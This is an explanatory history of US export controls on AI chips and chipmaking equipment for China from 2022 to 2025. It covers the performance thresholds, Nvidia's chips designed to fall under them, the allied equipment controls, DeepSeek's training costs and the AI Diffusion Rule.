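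One argument for restricting compute was that the US could not tell military buyers in China from civilian ones. Allen's CSIS paper, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, gives the best evidence for this. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university then bought the chips through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion made the buyers even harder to tell apart. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to supply civilian buyers without also supplying the military.

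The Xeon case shows how badly a ban on named buyers can fail. Shell companies can also evade a ban on a whole country, by buying chips outside China, and such a ban blocks far more ordinary buyers. The October rule stopped sales to hospitals and carmakers, and even to American companies' own data centres in China. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* had recognised that the components that matter most to security are often in common commercial use, so governments must choose between giving rivals too much and harming their own industry. The commission had preferred to risk selling too many AI chips rather than too few, and the administration now reversed that preference.

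### The chip test

Nvidia and AMD revealed part of the new policy on 1 September 2022, when it emerged that the Commerce Department had written to them requiring licences for their best AI chips. The October rule replaced these company-specific restrictions with a test for any manufacturer's chip. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Performance:** it scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance.
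- **Interconnect:** it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and excluding ordinary working memory.

The A100 only just met both thresholds. Its score of 4,992 was 4% above one, and the NVLink speed Nvidia lists for it, 600 gigabytes a second, exactly equaled the other. The match is so close that BIS probably chose the thresholds with the A100 in mind.

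| Nvidia chip | On sale from | Performance score | Fastest link | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 300GB/s | No |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 600GB/s | Yes |
| H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 900GB/s | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | about 5,300 | 64GB/s | No |

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, shows why BIS included the second condition. It does more arithmetic than an A100 but has no fast link to other chips. Allen's CSIS paper explains that the administration wanted to restrict chips that work together in data centres but not those used in individual computers.

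Because this test required both conditions, a chip with a link of 590 gigabytes a second would have needed no licence under it, however fast its arithmetic. Nvidia soon took advantage of this weakness with the A800 and H800.

The V100 was the best of Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips that fell below the limit on both measures. It was two generations behind the H100, so the rule initially kept roughly the same gap that the old policy would have allowed. But BIS had fixed the limit, so the gap would grow with each new American chip.

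BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips. If a company in China used American software to design a chip above the threshold, it needed a US licence even to send the design abroad for manufacture. BIS justified regulating this export from China by a Chinese company on the grounds that such chips had previously gone back to the Chinese military.

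### Supercomputers, factories and American engineers

A buyer who was denied A100s could try to make up for it with a larger number of weaker chips. To address this, the supercomputer rule applied according to what the buyer was building. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 80 feet long, 80 feet wide and as tall as the equipment racks. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

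An exporter who knew that a chip was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chip was well below the 4,800 threshold. The rule also covered parts and repairs, and BIS allowed no exceptions. However, the definition suited concerns about nuclear weapons design better than concerns about AI, because it is based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

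BIS also tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. Many foreign-made chips and computers now needed a US licence if one of the 28 was involved.

The limits on chipmaking equipment worked in several ways. BIS listed 11 types of deposition machine, most of which lay down thin films of metal such as cobalt and tungsten, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. For other goods, it asked what the receiving factory made. Any item subject to US jurisdiction needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would help to make chips at a Chinese plant producing any of these:

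- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND memory, which stores data permanently, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM at 18 nanometres or less.

The 2022 rule closed the gap that the words "uniquely required" had left in Trump's 2020 restrictions on SMIC. A general-purpose inspection machine now needed a licence if it was going to an advanced plant. If an exporter did not know what the plant made, a large class of chipmaking goods still needed a licence. BIS reviewed applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the US or friendly countries, which helped Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

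The rule threatened working production lines, because SMIC already made 14-nanometre chips and Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's main NAND producer, already made 128-layer memory. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* called this a departure from earlier measures, because the United States was trying to reduce China's existing chipmaking ability. BIS also required licences for goods that would help Chinese companies develop or make their own chipmaking machines.

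The last major part restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. BIS told them they needed a licence to supply, help supply or service equipment for the same kinds of advanced plant, even if the equipment contained nothing American. A US citizen working for a Dutch or Chinese company could therefore break the law by repairing a Dutch machine in Wuhan.

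The legal argument for this relied on a long chain of inference. The Export Control Reform Act let BIS control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could help China design nuclear weapons and missiles, and that because of military-civil fusion, an engineer couldn't know whether a particular factory's chips would be used that way. It therefore treated work at any factory making advanced chips as possible support for these weapons. In response, American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from YMTC within days, as they had from Fujian Jinhua in 2018.

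Sullivan had promised in September that companies would have an opportunity to comment "at the right time". BIS cited an urgent need to act and asked for comments only after issuing the rule, with a deadline of 12 December. The equipment limits took effect on 7 October, those on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing the controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

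### Would the rule hold China back or push it forward?

Critics had begun arguing in September that the restrictions would help Chinese chip designers. Those companies lacked the revenue to match Nvidia because few customers would buy chips that were not as good. Customers who switched from Nvidia also had to solve programming problems that its CUDA software had already solved. The critics argued that removing Nvidia from the market would give Chinese designers the revenue they lacked and give the whole Chinese industry a reason to build an alternative to CUDA.

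Allen accepted this reasoning in his CSIS paper, but argued that it applied only to a ban that covered nothing but chips. The October rule also restricted the means of making substitutes, a policy Allen described as "strangling with an intent to kill". A Chinese designer with plenty of new customers could not have a powerful chip made at TSMC, and SMIC would struggle to get the machines to make it in China. If China tried to build its own machines, it would lack American components.

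Both sides expected demand for Chinese chips to rise, but they disagreed about whether Chinese factories could meet it, and how soon. Allen saw two reasons for caution. Chinese companies had bought far more equipment than they needed because they expected new controls, and no one yet knew how long those stocks would last. China could also try to design chips with pirated software and make them with older manufacturing technology, though he expected this to be expensive and risky.

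The lack of allied support was a more serious gap. The commission had put lithography at the top of its list, but none of the 11 machines BIS controlled was for lithography. ASML of the Netherlands, together with Nikon and Canon of Japan, dominated that market. The Dutch had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, but in October 2022 neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had agreed to block immersion machines. ASML could still sell them to China if it used few enough American parts and kept its American staff out of the work. By acting alone, the administration risked giving foreign toolmakers the business it had taken from Applied Materials and Lam Research. But it also avoided months of negotiation during which China could have bought more.

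Others doubted that the controls would change Beijing's intentions much. On 16 October, nine days after the rule came out, Xi Jinping used his report to the Communist Party congress to call repeatedly for self-reliance in science and technology. The speech is weak evidence that the rule had united China behind that goal, because the party had made similar calls for years. Schneider, in *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, described a deep existing commitment that put the two countries at odds. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* later argued that China had also wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the controls expanded.

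That rebuts the charge that Washington created China's ambition, but Washington may still have removed an obstacle to it. Chinese AI companies had kept buying from Nvidia, and the rule gave them the same reason to look for domestic chips that the actions against ZTE and Huawei had given phone and server makers. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) treated the outcome as uncertain, which was the most defensible view at the time. The controls would work best if AI became important to military power before China could build its own machines. If China built them first, the United States would have given up sales and influence for a temporary advantage.

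The rule's first serious problem was that Nvidia kept selling chips to China that were only slightly weaker than its best. BIS later judged that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025).

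## 2023 and 2024: chips designed under the limits and the rules that followed

A fixed performance limit gives a seller a strong reason to build a product just below it. Under the October 2022 rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell an A100 to China. If Nvidia got the chip below the limit, it could sell as many as it liked. The company had told investors in August 2022 that about $400 million in quarterly sales to China was at risk (Fortune, 2023).

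The rule applied only to chips that reached both of its thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing a chip's links to other chips without reducing its computing speed. By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Chinese server makers were advertising a chip called the A800. The Express Tribune reported that its link speed was 400 gigabytes a second, down from the A100's 600. The 2023 H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

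The slower link slowed AI training only slightly. Suppose H100s spend 10% of a training run exchanging results over NVLink within each server. At 400 gigabytes a second, the exchanges take 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes 12.5% longer. The delay is smaller if the chips can exchange one set of results while calculating the next. Traffic between servers goes over a separate, much slower network, which Nvidia did not have to slow down. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*.

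Chinese designers who depended on TSMC did the same. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2022 that Biren, a Shanghai start-up, had lowered the advertised link speed of its best chip from 640 gigabytes a second to 576.

### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and sorted chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. For chips that their makers design or market for data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security created three tiers:

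- **Licence needed, with a presumption of denial for China:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice needed for China:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
- **Neither needed:** anything weaker.

A seller who gave notice had to wait 25 days while BIS and other agencies decided whether to object, and could not use this route to supply a military buyer. The rule did not cover chips for other uses, such as video games, if their TPP was below 4,800. Those with a higher TPP needed only the advance notice.

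Once BIS dropped the link-speed test, the rule covered the A800 and H800 because both exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800, though Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density test would cover them. The density test mattered more for small chips such as Nvidia's L4. The L4's TPP is only about 1,940, but three L4s together do more arithmetic than an A100. Its die is about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6, so it now needed a licence.

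Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" developing high-performance chips for China, because later rules would cover those chips too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that December that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

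Nvidia had already designed chips to fit under the new limits. On 9 November, a week before most of the rule took effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described three new ones in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Each stayed just below a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, the L20 had a density of 3.1 against 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 against 1,600. None of the three required advance notice.

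| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Fastest link (GB/s) | 2022 rule, for China | 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | 64 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | Notice |
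| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 64 | Free | Free |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 64 | Free | Free |

The density limit explains the H20's odd design. Nvidia built it on the H100's full die of 814 square millimetres and turned off much of the circuitry, which lowered the density because the idle silicon still counted as die area. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2, and lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850. The H20 was therefore close to the most powerful single-die chip Nvidia could sell to China without notifying anyone.

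BIS no longer limited link speed and did not limit memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 better memory than the H100 and restore the full link speed that it had cut from the H800. How the H20 compares with the H100 depends on the task. The table below compares one of each chip on a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that each chip runs at its full rated speed and that the model takes up 70 gigabytes of memory.

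| Task | H100 | H20 | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one token for one user | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds | Memory |
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds | Arithmetic |
| Train the model on two trillion tokens | 27 years | 180 years | Arithmetic |

The H20 generates an answer about 20% faster than the H100 because it reads the model's parameters from memory faster. But it takes nearly seven times as long to process the prompt. A chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together and can use each parameter thousands of times after reading it once, so the speed depends mainly on arithmetic, which the H20 does much more slowly. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic, so a developer would need about 6,700 H20s to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

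Even in writing answers, the H20's lead depends on how many users it serves at once. It can do about 74 calculations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte, and each conversation needs two calculations per one-byte parameter. With more than about 37 conversations in a batch, its arithmetic speed limits its output. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 conversations, though it may run out of memory first. This helps to explain why Tom's Hardware described the H20 as 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work, while Patel and his colleagues put it ahead in inference.

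Memory is also the part of an AI chip that has improved more slowly. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied Nvidia's best data-centre chip in each year from 2007 to 2025. Arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only every 2.7 years. BIS had limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, which was the scarcer resource.

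A buyer with enough H20s could still train models on them. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Despite Raimondo's warning, Washington did not restrict the chip until April 2025, under Trump.

### Chinese companies outside China

The 2022 rule had mainly covered shipments to China and Macau. BIS learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres abroad. It closed this route in 2023 by also basing the controls on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

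Suppose a company based in Beijing wants 5,000 H100s for its data centre in Malaysia. Under the 2022 rule, the seller could generally ship them without a licence because they were not going to China. Under the 2023 rule, the seller needs a licence if it knows who the buyer is, and BIS will presume it should refuse. The company cannot avoid this by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary, since the parent is still in Beijing. A Malaysian-owned company can buy the same chips for the same site without a licence.

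BIS also required licences for shipments to about 40 other countries that it considered security or proliferation risks, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It said it would generally approve these licences unless the buyer was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS wanted to make it harder for middlemen to pass chips on to China.

Neither measure stopped the Malaysian-owned company from renting its H100s to the one in Beijing. BIS said it was concerned about rented computing and asked the industry for suggestions, but imposed no limit.

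### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Biden administration left lithography machines out of the 2022 rule, then spent months trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict them. Biden met the two prime ministers in Washington in January 2023, and Sullivan reached an agreement with Dutch and Japanese officials there on 27 January. None of the three governments published the terms. Before the agreement, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not simply copy the American measures.

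Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Netherlands began requiring them on 1 September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and for some deposition equipment. Neither government named China as the target.

The Dutch left out two slightly older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can still make 7-nanometre chips with repeated passes. Neither country copied the American ban on citizens working at advanced Chinese plants.

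In October 2023, BIS tried to cover the older Dutch machines itself. It replaced its usual 25% test for American content with a minimum of zero for these models if they were going to an advanced Chinese plant and the exporting country did not control them, so a single American part was enough to bring a machine under US rules. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

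Chinese factories had plenty of time to buy machines, because the Dutch controls took effect almost 11 months after the American rule and ASML had licences to ship some of the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and reached 49% in early 2024. China spent $36.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

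Fear of the controls explains only part of this. ASML said it had been able to fill less than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years, and caught up when customers elsewhere delayed theirs. Most of the machines were for older kinds of chips. But the extra months clearly helped Chinese companies, and BIS had foreseen the danger. In its 2023 rule, it defended acting quickly in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on key equipment.

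### December 2024: memory, machines and 140 new listings

The Biden administration issued its next large package of rules on 2 December 2024, seven weeks before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list of controlled goods, in the first controls aimed specifically at HBM. A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack of the HBM3 generation moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so it scores more than 7. Every kind of HBM then in production was over the limit. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to memory made in South Korea.

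The HBM control was meant to deprive Chinese designers of a part that their own suppliers could not yet make well, but it did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company that could no longer buy HBM stacks for its own chip could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached.

The package also imposed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) says most belonged to China's equipment industry. Others were suppliers and shell companies that might pass goods to Huawei or SMIC. The listings extended the policy of keeping China from building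 its own chipmaking equipment.

BIS also wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for equipment going to China and a stricter one for shipments involving 16 of the listed organisations. Under both, foreign-made equipment can fall under US control because it contains a chip made with American machines. Nearly every modern etching or deposition machine contains such a chip, so a foreign toolmaker could not avoid the rules by removing other American parts.

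BIS then exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. Earlier in 2024, American officials had threatened to use the rule against Japanese and Dutch companies if their governments did not tighten their own controls. The exemption rewarded the two countries for cooperating, while toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia remained covered. It also left the most important foreign machines under Dutch and Japanese law, with any gaps that remained in those laws.

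Buyers again had time to prepare. News of a possible HBM ban had circulated since the summer, and most of the package did not take effect until 31 December. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled HBM before the controls began.

### January 2025: making foundries check their customers

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, so it may not know how powerful a chip will be. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In late 2024, it emerged that large numbers of processor dies TSMC had made for another company had ended up with Huawei.

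The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the warning sign was inadequate. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits, as Nvidia's L4 does with about 36 billion. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a different company package them into a more powerful product. Some contracts also prevented foundries from studying the design files that might have revealed a chip's purpose.

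The new rule, issued in the last week of Biden's term, reversed the burden of proof. A foundry had to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a restricted data-centre chip. It needed a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world unless it could rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

1. **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could also qualify, at first without applying, if they gave the foundry information that it would report to BIS every quarter.
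2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 named companies packaged the chip and confirmed the number of transistors.

To allow for rising transistor counts in ordinary chips, BIS set a limit for products without HBM that would rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

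BIS accepted this cruder measure of a chip's usefulness for AI because it was easier to verify than TPP. TPP measures performance, which a dishonest customer can understate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it or the packaging company can check the number of transistors. A customer could still order dies with fewer than 30 billion transistors, but it would have to get any larger product past a packaging company that BIS had approved. Alongside the rule, BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

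### Could better rules have lasted longer?

One explanation for the repeated revisions is that BIS designed the rules badly. The A800 is the best evidence, because anyone reading the 2022 rule could see the gap, and within a month Nvidia had a chip on the market that fit it. BIS could have closed the gap in 2022 by using a TPP limit alone.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, found that the later limits could also be improved. They modelled many possible chips that would comply with the rules. The best of these chips wrote answers 27% faster than a restricted chip they used for comparison, and processed prompts 4% faster. Measures that combined arithmetic speed with features of a chip's design predicted its performance on AI tasks far more precisely than arithmetic speed alone. Their work suggests that BIS could have written a rule that blocked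 more useful AI chips while restricting fewer gaming chips.

The other explanation is that sellers and buyers will adapt to any rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the 2023 definition did cover the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. This is mostly right about training. The H800 had kept all of the H100's TPP, while the H20 had only 15% of it, so the improved 2023 rule greatly reduced what Nvidia could legally offer. The argument is less convincing about inference. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* estimates that companies legally delivered roughly a million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, although the 2023 rule had already banned new H800 sales.

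BIS may have had good reason to leave the H20 unrestricted. It said in 2023 that it was changing the limits "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled", and the H20 was a poor chip for training. A memory limit then would have covered more ordinary commercial products and cost American companies more sales. But BIS defined the danger too narrowly by focusing on training, since it also cited military uses, such as target recognition, that depend on running trained models.

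Better definitions would have helped much less with equipment and foundries. Chinese factories bought machines because they expected new controls, whatever the details. BIS could have stopped them only by acting sooner, which would have meant acting without the Dutch and the Japanese, whose machines mattered most. A customer who lies to a foundry can evade controls based on even a perfect measure of performance. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* concludes that the controls work but need continual updates and stronger enforcement. That is reasonable, but buyers also learn from frequent updates to stock up before the next one.

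## December 2024 to May 2025: DeepSeek and the worldwide licensing plan

In late December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that scored about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to meet the 2022 rule. Less than three weeks later, the Biden administration issued its broadest chip rule, which would have required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders. The model and the new rule renewed debate over whether the controls worked. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

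### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", which divides its parameters into many small groups and selects a few groups for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training cost, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

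| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The whole job would have kept the 2,048 chips busy for about 57 days. The main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting six per token for each parameter in use. Each chip therefore did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or 35% of its rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. DeepSeek saved money mainly by needing fewer operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text and needed about 31 million H100-hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek.

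The $5.6 million is the estimated cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been about $61 million for 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each. The figure probably also leaves out the cost of developing an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose answers were used to train V3. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for fine-tuning seem too few to cover that work.

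DeepSeek released R1 itself on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3 by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the training program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer. DeepSeek later disclosed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on a first version and 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create training data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That is 5% of what V3 needed, though it again leaves out the cost of V3 and of failed experiments.

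A week after R1's release, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected.

### Had the controls failed?

Some critics concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had almost caught up. Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

DeepSeek's methods give the second group some support. Developers often split the arithmetic for each layer of a model among the chips in a server, which sends heavy traffic over NVLink, the link that Nvidia had slowed in the H800. DeepSeek cut the model's memory needs so that it could avoid this technique, and it scheduled most of the remaining communication to happen during calculation. But its two largest savings, the mixture of experts and arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, lower costs on any chip, so DeepSeek had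 good reason to use them regardless of US policy.

Supporters of the controls pointed out that Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023. They argued that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips bought before BIS closed the gap in its 2022 rule, so its success was evidence against that rule but offered little evidence about the stricter one that replaced it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs. DeepSeek was also not especially short of hardware by Chinese standards. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H20s, although DeepSeek did not confirm this.

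The supporters had the better explanation of where the hardware came from. It also implies that chip controls take effect slowly, because a company can train competitive models for years on chips it bought before a ban. R1 suggested that a company with a good base model can make large improvements with a few hundred chips, too few for any export rule to reliably keep out of China.

DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, and companies with more chips could benefit more from them. Later Chinese models are a better test of whether a shortage of computing power has held China back.

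### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, between the releases of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Earlier rules had required licences for China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for every destination, with exceptions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called it perhaps the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history.

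BIS in effect sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States or 18 partners could buy without limit for use within this group. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere, or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced models.
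- **Embargoed countries.** China, the rest of Country Group D:5, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- **Everyone else.** The middle tier ranged from Poland, Switzerland and Israel to India, Brazil and the Gulf states. It faced new limits on quantity.

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a limit of 790 million allows about 50,000 of them.

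| Who in the middle tier could buy | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country under ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government signed a security agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
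| The same company, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The limits on a country and on an approved company applied to all the chips installed there combined, so they did not reset each year. Newer chips would also have used up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 and H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the country cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards the country cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities and hospitals. But 1,700 H100s could have repeated all of V3's training in about 68 days, and thirty buyers in one country could have obtained more chips each year through this exception than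 the country's entire cap. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, and sellers had to tell BIS about shipments of more than about 200 H100s.

Companies that wanted more could apply for approval as trusted data-centre operators if they met security standards. A company from the middle tier got a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

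An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. Such a company could therefore have installed more chips in Malaysia than all the ordinary licence-holders there combined.

The rule also contained the first US export control on AI models themselves. It covered the weights (the parameters a model learns in training) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what V3 took. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach that threshold in about a month. Sending such weights outside the allied group would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, unless the recipient was a company based in that group that stored them securely. The foreign direct product rule extended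 the control to weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to US export controls.

BIS exempted any model whose developer had published its weights, as DeepSeek and Meta do. It also exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal it. As published models improved, the control would have covered fewer unpublished ones. People abroad could still use American models over the internet.

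### The reasons for a worldwide rule

BIS's first concern was chip diversion. Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS argued that it could examine every risky sale only if it required licenses worldwide. It worried more about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS considered a single theft serious enough to justify refusing most license applications.

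The other main concern was where companies built the clusters for training the most advanced models. BIS wanted them in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and the White House said the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". Keeping the largest clusters in a few countries would also give governments time to study the risks of each generation of models before other countries could train comparable ones.

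To do this, BIS set the limits for approved middle-tier companies at roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Sullivan had rejected this kind of "sliding scale" for China in 2022, and BIS was now proposing one for most of the world. But the administration also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and each limit on sales to the middle tier made that harder unless buyers had no other good source of chips.

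### What companies and governments objected to

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". It complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. It also said the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. That last claim was misleading, because BIS had widened an existing exception to let sellers send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group without an individual licence.

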